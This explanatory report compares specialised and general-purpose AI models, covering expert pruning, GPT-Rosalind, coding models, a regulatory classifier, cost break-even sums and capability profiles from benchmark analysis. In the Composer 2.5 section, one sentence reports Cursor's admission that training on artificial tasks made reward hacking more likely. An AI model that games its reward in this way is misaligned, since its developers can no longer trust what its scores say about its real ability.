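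A developer can also pre-train a model so that parts of it can be removed later. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, one document may use nearly all the experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts, so experts for related subjects grouped together. With only 25% of the experts kept, their model's score on subject tests fell by about 1 percentage point, while a standard model's fell by about 10. With all its experts, their model scored slightly lower than the standard one on four of five sets of tests. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies further training to existing models to move chosen knowledge into experts that developers can remove.

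These methods all begin with broad training. EMO makes narrow models easier to extract, but someone still has to train the large model first.

### Three ways to make a translator

Translation allows a rough comparison between building a narrow model, adapting a general one and cutting one down. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, pruned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and compared the pruned versions with two existing translation models. The scores are averages over five languages, translated both to and from English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

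| Model | How developers made it | Parameters | FLoRes test | WMT24++ test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | General training | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| Pruned GPT-OSS | Half the experts removed, no retraining | 11.3 billion | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| Pruned GPT-OSS | 87.5% of experts removed, then distillation | 4.2 billion | 0.871 | 0.747 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | General model adapted to translation | 4.3 billion | 0.945 | 0.852 |
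| NLLB-200 | Trained specifically for translation | 3.3 billion | 0.918 | 0.784 |

Translation needed only about half of the large model's experts. Martin and colleagues used four languages to choose which experts to keep, and the pruned model also performed well in three others (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin), which suggests that many of the relevant experts are used for several languages. But heavy pruning was a poor way to make a small translator. At around 4 billion parameters, an adapted small general model performed best, and the purpose-built NLLB also beat the pruned model.

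The table shows that a model trained specifically for translation can be useful without first learning to write software or answer legal questions. It can't show which method is best in principle, because the models differ in age, training data and architecture. The adapted model's lead may come from broader pre-training, better data or both.

### What lets narrow training work?

AlphaFold is a clearer success for narrow training because it predicts protein shapes without having learned from general text. Narrow training might work in some fields because data is plentiful, a model can learn the task gradually, and designers can build knowledge into the model.

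Jumper and colleagues could train AlphaFold on many protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Such data matters, but the parity experiment shows that quantity isn't enough. Networks trained only on the composite task failed despite a practically unlimited supply of examples with correct answers.

The structure of the task probably matters more. A predicted protein shape can be partly right, and moving one section closer to its true position reduces the error, so training can improve the prediction a little at a time. In a parity task that depends on 16 bits, however, finding 15 of them does not reduce a network's error. Narrow data can also include easier examples that a model can learn from first. Driving records cover empty roads as well as crowded junctions, so a model could learn to stay in its lane before it learned to handle heavy traffic.

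Michaud and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a system that doesn't need broad training on text, but they mention this in passing and don't test it. Even if they are right, a driving model still needs training on a wide range of roads, weather and behaviour by other drivers.

Designers can also supply some of the steps themselves. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Its design also reflects the geometry of three-dimensional shapes. The network doesn't have to discover these principles from scratch. Similarly, the composite task in the parity puzzle would be easy if designers told the network which positions belong to each simple task.

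Everyday software development has only some of these advantages. Code is plentiful, and a model can learn to predict it gradually, starting with brackets and common commands. Programming languages also have exact rules that designers could build into a system. But customers describe the program they want in ordinary language, and it may deal with payroll, hospital appointments or tax. It would be hard to list everything a model must understand to turn such requests into working software, and harder still to build it all in by hand. A model for a fixed job, such as completing lines of Python, could plausibly do without most general training. There is much more reason to start from a general-purpose base when building a model that takes instructions from customers.

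## How much better is a specialised model in its own field?

The gain from specialising a general-purpose model depends largely on what that model could already do. OpenAI's life-science model GPT‑Rosalind beat its base model by only a few percentage points, while one coding model solved more than seven times as many problems as its base model on a hard test. A specialised model may also be cheaper or faster to run, which matters more to some buyers than a small gain in accuracy.

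### How developers specialise a general model

Continued pre-training repeats the first stage of training, but takes much of the text from one field, such as law reports or genetics papers. It requires a great deal of text but no worked answers, and it teaches the model vocabulary and facts that were rare in its earlier training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a coding model that went through "mid-training", a common name for this kind of stage, before reinforcement learning.

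Supervised fine-tuning uses tasks paired with good answers. For a task x and an answer of T tokens, it lowers

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to yₜ, the next token of the expert's answer, given the task and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training corrects the model most where it would have written something else. This works well for teaching a format or a routine, but someone has to supply the answers, and the model learns any mistakes in them.

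Developers can also use reinforcement learning on tasks from the field. But if a task takes hours, a single score at the end does little to show which step went wrong. Cursor, which makes a code editor, added feedback on individual steps when it trained its model Composer 2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For example, when the model tried to use a tool that wasn't available, Cursor inserted a short reminder of the available tools at that point. The reminder changed the model's probabilities for its next move, and training then pushed the model towards those probabilities even when the reminder was absent.

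Tools extend what a model can do without changing its parameters. When OpenAI launched the first GPT‑Rosalind in April 2026, it also released a plug-in that connects models to more than 50 biology databases, literature sources and software tools. Anyone can use the plug-in with OpenAI's general-purpose models. Comparing GPT‑Rosalind with the plug-in to a general-purpose model without it would therefore measure the effect of the tools as well as the training.

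### GPT‑Rosalind and its base model

OpenAI compared the June 2026 version, GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5, with its base model, GPT‑5.5. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5 further on life-science data, trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse. The table shows the share of tasks that each model got right at the first attempt.

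| Field | GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 | GPT‑5.5 | Tokens per answer, GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 | Tokens per answer, GPT‑5.5 | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 27,134 | 29,232 | −7% |
| Genomics | 21.6% | 20.4% | 16,721 | 24,270 | −31% |
| Life-science research | 63.4% | 58.8% | 34,439 | 33,351 | +3% |
| Laboratory work | 63.2% | 55.8% | 45,391 | 47,951 | −5% |

The specialised model scored higher in all four fields, by between 1.2 and 7.4 points. It gained most in laboratory work, where the models had to connect changes in real procedures with their results. The smallest gain, in genomics, would amount to six more correct answers on a 500-question test. The system card gives no margins of error for these scores, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

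OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them with experts from industry. It also uses the life-science research test to guide development, so the model may do better on that test than on an outsider's. The test is broad, though. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* lists six kinds of work in it, including weighing evidence and designing experiments. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) points out that the published ranking left out Anthropic's models, so GPT‑Rosalind's first place doesn't show that it was the best model available.

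Genomics shows why accuracy and cost need separate figures. The product page OpenAI's *Rosalind* advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" for that field. The figure follows from multiplying the gain in accuracy by the saving in tokens:

(21.6 / 20.4) × (24,270 / 16,721) ≈ 1.06 × 1.45 ≈ 1.54

Most of the 53.7% increase comes from shorter outputs, though a customer could mistake it for a big jump in scientific ability. The model still failed almost four in five genomics tasks. Shorter outputs usually arrive sooner, but they save money only if the specialised model's price per token isn't much higher. In life-science research, GPT‑Rosalind used slightly more tokens than its base model, so it improved only in accuracy there.

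The first GPT‑Rosalind had a similarly small lead over the general-purpose GPT‑5.4. It scored 75.1% against 73.2% on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI reported that it also beat GPT‑5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, another public test. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, also tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating new sequences. These rankings compare the model with people, so they don't show how much the specialised training added.

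### Coding models gain more

Cognition made SWE‑2 Flash by further training Inkling-Small, a general-purpose open model from the American company Thinking Machines. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the extra training accounts for the difference in their scores. Cognition reported that the score rose from 3.2% to 24.0% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, and from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets long tasks in a computer's command line.

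Before specialisation, OpenAI's flagship GPT‑5.5 had already learned a great deal of biology, whereas Inkling-Small could hardly do these coding tasks. Code is also easy to check automatically, while many questions in drug discovery require an experiment.

Specialised training can also make a smaller model good enough to replace a larger one. Cognition's earlier SWE‑2 has about ten times as many parameters as SWE‑2 Flash and uses almost nine times as many for each token. The two models scored almost the same on FrontierCode 2.0 (23.8% and 24.0%), but the larger one scored clearly higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (27.3% to 20.0%) and on a third coding test, DeepSWE (73.0% to 60.1%). A customer whose work resembles FrontierCode would get about the same results from the smaller model with much less computing, while a customer who needs long command-line tasks done would lose some accuracy.

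In late November 2026 Cognition released SWE‑2.1. Like SWE‑2, it was made by giving Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, further reinforcement learning. The table compares it with SWE‑2 and three general-purpose models, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Kimi K3.1 is newer than the base Cognition used.

| Test (score, higher is better) | SWE‑2.1 | SWE‑2 | Kimi K3.1 | GPT‑6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
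|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 41.3 | 24.1 | 19.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.8 |
| ProgramBench | 44.0 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 71.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 77.4 |
| SWE Marathon | 54.9 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

SWE‑2.1 improved greatly on SWE‑2, which started from the same base model. It scored twice as high as the newer Kimi on FrontierCode but almost ten points lower on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model with a strong coding emphasis, beat SWE‑2.1 on all five tests. Cognition improved its coding specialist partly by broadening the training. It added tasks from science and cybersecurity, and it credits much of the model's progress to "targeting general intelligence and long-horizon workflows".

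Cursor's Composer 2.5 came closer to the leading general-purpose models of its time. It scored 79.8% on the multilingual version of SWE-Bench and 63.2% on Cursor's own test, roughly matching Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. It cost less than $1 per task on Cursor's test, while the competing models cost up to $11.

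Some of that saving probably comes from building Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released openly, so Cursor didn't have to pay for the original pre-training. Cursor then put 85% of the computing budget into its own training. The Indian Express reported a Cursor vice-president as saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the previous version, Composer 2. Calling such a model a fine-tuned Kimi is accurate but understates how much work Cursor did afterwards. Cursor also admitted that training Composer 2.5 on large numbers of artificial tasks had made reward hacking more likely.

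Specialised training can change a model's habits instead of adding to its knowledge. Poolside, an American company, says that training mainly taught its coding model Laguna S 2.1 to check its work and to persist when an approach fails. The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* (2026) reports that the model, which uses 8 billion parameters per token, scored 40.4% on DeepSWE, while some open models with more than a trillion parameters in total scored below 10%. When Poolside turned off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, the score fell to 16.5%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on writing many more tokens, so its small size doesn't guarantee that an answer takes little compute.

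OpenAI, by contrast, has moved its coding specialism back into its main models. GPT‑5‑Codex, released in September 2025, was a version of GPT‑5 with further training for software work, and several more Codex models followed. In March 2026 OpenAI built their coding skills into the general-purpose GPT‑5.4. "Codex" remains the name of its coding agent, which now runs on the main models. The separate model had served as a stage in development, and customers no longer had to choose between strong coding and strong general ability.

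All the scores for Cognition's, Cursor's and Poolside's models come from the companies that sell them. Outsiders wrote some of the tests, which makes it harder for a company to choose questions that favour its model. But the company still chooses which results to publish and how long its model may work on each task.

### A small model for financial regulations

Coding models have to handle a wide range of requests. A study from the University of Cambridge suggests that specialisation is better suited to a fixed, repetitive job. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, by Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, compared a small language model for regulatory text with six leading general-purpose models. The models had to classify documents at two levels, by type and by the obligation each contains, a routine task in compliance departments.

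On rules against money laundering, the specialised model beat the best of the six, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. On cryptocurrency rules, the lead was 21 points, or 72%. These gains imply scores of about 58% against 42% for money laundering and 50% against 29% for cryptocurrency. The specialised model was still far from reliable enough to work without human checking.

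The specialised model's other advantages were larger. It cost one-eightieth as much to run and used an estimated two-hundredth of the energy. It could process about 250,000 pages a day on a single graphics chip. The general-purpose models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as the specialised model did. A bank that has to justify its decisions to a regulator may value consistency as much as accuracy.

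Small gains multiplied when one step depended on another. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop built a process in which the specialised model identified relevant documents, a general-purpose model extracted passages, and the specialised model classified them. It handled 64% more money-laundering documents correctly than a process built on the best general-purpose model. If the two specialised steps had each succeeded 1.28 times as often, for example, the whole process would have succeeded about 1.64 times as often (1.28 × 1.28).

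The study also tested a version of the model on categories it had never seen. After training on several other sets of categories, it scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for Mistral 3 Instruct, an open general-purpose model without the regulatory training. The model had therefore learned something about classification in general, but its low score suggests that most of its advantage depends on labelled examples of the exact task.

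The researchers had a stake in the result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) identifies Ashton-Lelliott as a data scientist at RegGenome, the company that developed the specialised model, and Wardrop as the founder of the research project the company belongs to. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap in accuracy. The gap in running costs is harder to close, because a large model does much more arithmetic to sort the same page.

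### What happens when a better general model arrives?

A specialised model's lead may last only until the next general-purpose release. Bloomberg, the financial data company, introduced BloombergGPT in March 2023. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues found in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) that GPT‑4 did better on several of the same tests, including questions that required calculations from company reports. GPT‑4 had no special financial training, but it was a much stronger model overall. BloombergGPT kept a lead at picking out the names of people and organisations.

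In medicine, too, a general-purpose model overtook a specialised one. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, GPT‑4 scored 90.2% with a prompting method called Medprompt, while Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. GPT‑4's error rate was therefore 27% lower. For each new question, Medprompt found similar questions with known answers and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT‑4 had written for them. It then ran the question several times with the answer options in a different order and took the most common answer. These repeated attempts made each of GPT‑4's answers more expensive.

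The same thing has since happened within the GPT‑Rosalind series. OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind‑6 on 30 October 2026, less than five months after version 5.5. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), citing the system card, reported that it has exactly the same parameters as the general-purpose GPT‑6 Astra, with no extra training for biology. OpenAI had specialised version 5.5 through training, but for GPT‑Rosalind‑6 it changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

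| OpenAI's October tests | GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5, extra biology training | GPT‑Rosalind‑6, same parameters as GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Genomics | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks from working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

Moving to a stronger general-purpose model raised these scores by 17 to 21 points, while biology training had raised scores in the same three fields by 1 to 5 points in June. The gains aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's October scores for version 5.5 differ from its June scores, presumably because the tests or their settings changed. The October tests also used the largest reasoning budget that OpenAI tried. Even so, the new general-purpose model clearly overtook the older specialised one. Biology training might improve GPT‑6 Astra too, but OpenAI evidently judged that it could offer a better life-science model without that training.

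The older pattern is weaker in coding. General-purpose models still lead most of the tests Cognition reported, but specialised versions of open models have come close on some tasks and can cost much less. Cursor doesn't plan to keep relying on open models, though. The Decoder reported that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the compute.

### When does specialisation pay for itself?

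The short life of a base model matters because the developer pays for specialisation in advance and recovers the money through use. Suppose a company spends $2 million on specialising a model, and the result saves one cent per query compared with the general-purpose alternative. The number of queries it needs to break even is

$2,000,000 / $0.01 = 200 million

If a better base model makes the specialised one obsolete after six months, the company needs about 1.1 million queries a day. If that happens after 149 days, the time between GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 and GPT‑Rosalind‑6, it needs about 1.3 million. A popular coding assistant might reach that volume, but a hospital's internal research tool almost certainly wouldn't.

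Greater accuracy can justify the expense at much lower volumes. If F is the cost of specialising, s the saving per query, a the gain in accuracy and v the value of one more correct answer, then

queries to break even = F / (s + a × v)

| Invented case, with F = $2 million and s = $0.01 | Gain in accuracy (a) | Value of an extra correct answer (v) | Queries to break even | Queries a day over six months |
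|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper but no more accurate | None | Not relevant | 200 million | 1.1 million |
| Routine customer questions | 2 points | $0.50 | 100 million | 550,000 |
| Drug research | 2 points | $100 | 1 million | 5,500 |

A two-point gain like the one in medicinal chemistry can therefore be worth paying for if correct answers are valuable enough. The calculation depends on the company being able to tell which answers are correct. If a chemist has to check every suggestion anyway, one more correct suggestion may save less than $100.

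The company can also reuse its worked examples, test questions and training environments when the base model changes, although it has to redo the training. If $1.2 million of the original $2 million went into these materials, specialising the next base would cost $800,000. At a saving of one cent per query, the company would need 80 million queries to recover that, or about 440,000 a day over six months.

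## How do models' strengths and weaknesses differ in practice?

A new general-purpose model is usually better than an old one at nearly everything. Models released around the same time are closer in overall ability, so a buyer choosing between them needs to compare their strengths and weaknesses in specific areas. Two models can tie on a leading index and still be 12 points apart on a test of scientific work.

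### How does a table of scores become a profile?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A table of models' scores on several benchmarks gives a rough capability profile of each model, but the profiles are hard to read because the benchmarks overlap in the skills they measure. For example, *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that SWE-Bench Pro scores depend most on coding skill, but also somewhat on maths skill.

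Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a smaller number of patterns behind the columns. It first finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. For two tests with positively correlated scores on a standard scale, the components are always

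first component = (coding + maths) / √2

second component = (coding − maths) / √2

A model that is 1.5 units above average in coding and 0.5 above average in maths scores 1.41 on the first measure, which gives its overall level, and 0.71 on the second, which reflects how much stronger it is in coding than in maths.

The more closely the benchmarks agree, the more the first component captures. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the variance is

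share = (1 + (p − 1) · r) / p

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Across all pairs it was 0.73. If every pair had that correlation, a single factor would account for about 75% of the variance in the models' results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor did account for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

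Even with correlations this high, two tests can rank different models first. If they rank five models the same way except that the top two swap places and the bottom two swap places, the correlation is 0.8. Including old models also raises the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT‑2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI warns that correlations might be lower between benchmarks covering a shorter period.

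### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, its single score for overall ability. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were positive for all twelve benchmarks listed, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the maths test FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others.

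The second component separates the benchmarks into two groups.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
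| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |

The benchmarks with positive weights are agentic, meaning that they require a model to carry out a task over many steps. A colleague of the analyst looked at the list and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claudes, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT‑5 and GPT‑4o-mini. A low score means that a model's results lean towards maths and vision after accounting for its overall level, not that the model is good at maths in absolute terms.

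Claude was weak at video and pictures of physical situations. It did well on tests of operating a computer, which often requires reading screenshots, so "bad at vision" is too broad a description.

The evidence for this second component is weak. Epoch AI compared each component with those that appear in random data of the same shape, and the second was only borderline significant. The models are also related, so five Claude models with similar training provide less evidence than five independent models would.

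Many scores in the table were also missing. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. It then applied a logit transformation, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and filled each remaining gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a Claude model's closest neighbours were other Claude models, this could have made the family look more uniform than it was.

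Later results support the coding half of the pattern better than the maths half. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the organisation calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering. The general index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

predicted score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The method calculates a maths index by keeping D and α fixed and finding the C that best fits the model's maths scores alone. For example, on an invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.1, a model with a general index of 155 should score 62%. If it averages 73% on maths benchmarks with the same D and α, its maths index is 160, five points above its general index.

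By this measure, most generations of Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general index predicts, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). But the maths indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indices, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models. A month later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of GPT‑5.5 at about 75%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. In early 2026, Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier. A weakness in one generation of models therefore doesn't reliably predict a weakness in the next.

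### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Both worlds would produce roughly the same scores.

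Specialising would have very different effects in the two worlds. In the deep world, if a company worked only on coding, its models would also get better at law, biology and image understanding with little delay, so their abilities would stay fairly even. In the contingent world, the models would pull ahead in coding while their other skills stalled until the company paid to improve them.

Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries might be stronger evidence. But they might buy those environments even in a deep world, if training for one industry improved performance in many others. Claude's later gains in maths fit either explanation, since they could have come from more maths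 training or from greater general ability.

GPT‑5 improved on GPT‑4 in some abilities but not others. In the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, its total score was 30 points higher, including gains of seven points for reasoning about new problems and six each for maths and sound. Its scores for storing memories, retrieving them and working quickly were the same as GPT‑4's.

One way to separate the explanations is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from the training data, and check whether scores follow the general component. A close match would favour the deep world explanation. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because they don't know what data the models were trained on. Benchmarks that leading models fail may also attract more attention, which would make abilities look more separate than they are. Experiments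 that deliberately change the training data, such as those on transfer, avoid these problems but usually involve much smaller models.

A recent robotics result comes fairly close to the proposed test. In RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and GPT‑6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The two models were about equally capable overall, so their similar scores are what we would expect in a deep world. Fable 5.2 then scored 64.9%, while its score on the coding test FrontierSWE v2 rose much less, from 56.3% to 69.9%. The larger gain in robotics suggests that Anthropic improved something more specific than general ability, such as how the model interprets camera images. Anthropic says the model improved even at robot tasks it had never been explicitly trained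 on, but it could still have been trained on related ones.

Statistical studies don't settle the number of abilities either. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three factors in 29 language models and another, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), that found eight in 60. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep.

Zhu therefore tested whether a model's profile helps to predict its score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. The data covered 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks, four of which involve professional or agentic work. Zhu predicted the scores on each of those four from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation in the scores, and a profile with three factors explained 81%. The profile's advantage was small but statistically significant. It disappeared with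 prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

The main factor in Zhu's data also rose with release date, which accounted for about half of its variation. Again, this could be because newer models share a stronger general ability or because they benefit from more work on every skill. None of the twelve benchmarks tested image understanding, so the study couldn't detect the weakness in vision that appeared in the earlier Claude models.

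### Four scores instead of one

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a model that describes each test-taker by four abilities. The lab wanted to compare AI with people, which a single scale does badly. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

A simplified version of its formula is

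score = σ(a · θ − b)

Here θ lists the test-taker's abilities and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The loadings, a, set how much each ability counts on that benchmark. The product a · θ is the sum of the abilities, each multiplied by its loading. The full version also allows for guessing, so the expected score on a test with four options per question is never below 25%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have b = 1.5. Benchmark 1 has loadings of (1.5, 0.2), so it depends mostly on the first ability, and benchmark 2 has loadings of (0.2, 1.5). A model with abilities (2, 0) gets 1.5 × 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 on benchmark 1, and σ(1.5) is 82%.

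| Model | Abilities | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | (2, 0) | 82% | 25% | 53% |
| All-rounder | (1, 1) | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The models have nearly the same average score but very different profiles. An index that gives each model a single ability score would treat these two benchmarks as equally difficult and predict about 53% for the specialist on each. The first prediction would be 28 points too low and the second 28 points too high.

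The Policy Lab named its four axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled non-specialists |
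| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests such as BoolQ | Unclear, since no leading model has taken the main tests |

The Policy Lab says the benchmarks in the second row mostly reward broad recall, and even a specialist with a PhD in chemistry scores only 43% on one of them. The row therefore doesn't show that AI is better than experts at doing science. The fourth axis may reflect the age of the tests more than a distinct skill.

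Only 6% of the cells in the Policy Lab's table contained a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, several sets of axes could explain the results, and repeated runs produced two different sets. The researchers added two assumptions, known as priors. The first fixed the order of the human groups, with experts at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every ability. The second weakly assumed that each new model in a family improves on the last. With both priors, all ten runs produced the same four axes, though four runs still placed the human groups differently.

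The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. Its total log probability density for the actual scores was about 1,000 points higher, with a standard error of 33. Removing both priors reduced this advantage by only about 107 points, so most of the gain came from the extra axes. But the data included people and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis fits especially badly, so some of the gain probably reflects differences between people and AI rather than differences among AI models.

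The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, which isn't always possible in real work. A brilliant programmer who can't read the error message in a screenshot may be unable to fix the error. The Policy Lab tried a version that required all the skills at once, but the runs didn't converge on an answer.

More detailed data could help show how models' strengths and weaknesses differ. The Policy Lab used one score per benchmark, while *SkillEval* (2026) uses the answers to individual questions. It records which skills each question needs, then estimates a model's ability in each skill. A single maths benchmark can then show that a model is good at algebra but poor at geometry.

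### Where do the leading models diverge?

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra tied at 53 points in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis published in September 2026. A week earlier, Fable had led 66 to 61, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the benchmarks in two quick updates, and the lead fell from five points to two and then to zero.

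Despite the tie, the models' scores differed by task. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 64.6% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at a computer's command line, and by 41.4% to 31.4% on automating business processes. Fable led by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They were almost level at operating a computer. Journal du Net chose these results for *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) because the test conditions were similar, which is rare when companies publish their own scores.

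By November both companies had released newer models. OpenAI published the comparison below, which Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* relays.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT‑6.2 Astra | Cost, Fable | Cost, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Changing existing software | 45.6% | 44.2% | $44.70 | $5.97 |
| BenchCAD Core | Making 3D parts from drawings | 83.5% | 82.5% | $50.77 | $5.43 |
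| AutomationBench | Business processes | 51.4% | 52.4% | $4.64 | $0.83 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work | 73.3% | 77.1% | $45.21 | $7.15 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 72.8% | 78.3% | $60.05 | $2.89 |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal assignments | 7.2% | 15.0% | $39.84 | $6.35 |

The models are nearly equal at coding, but Astra passes about twice as many legal assignments, though it still fails 85% of them. The models differ most in cost, which an index of ability doesn't measure.

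Gaps of a few points between benchmark scores are hard to interpret. On Agents' Last Exam, Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, and the models used different reasoning settings, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Published scores for the older GPT‑6 Astra on the same version of Terminal-Bench Science range from 64.6% to 68.1%, a spread of 3.5 points, which is almost as large as the gap between the two newer models in the table.

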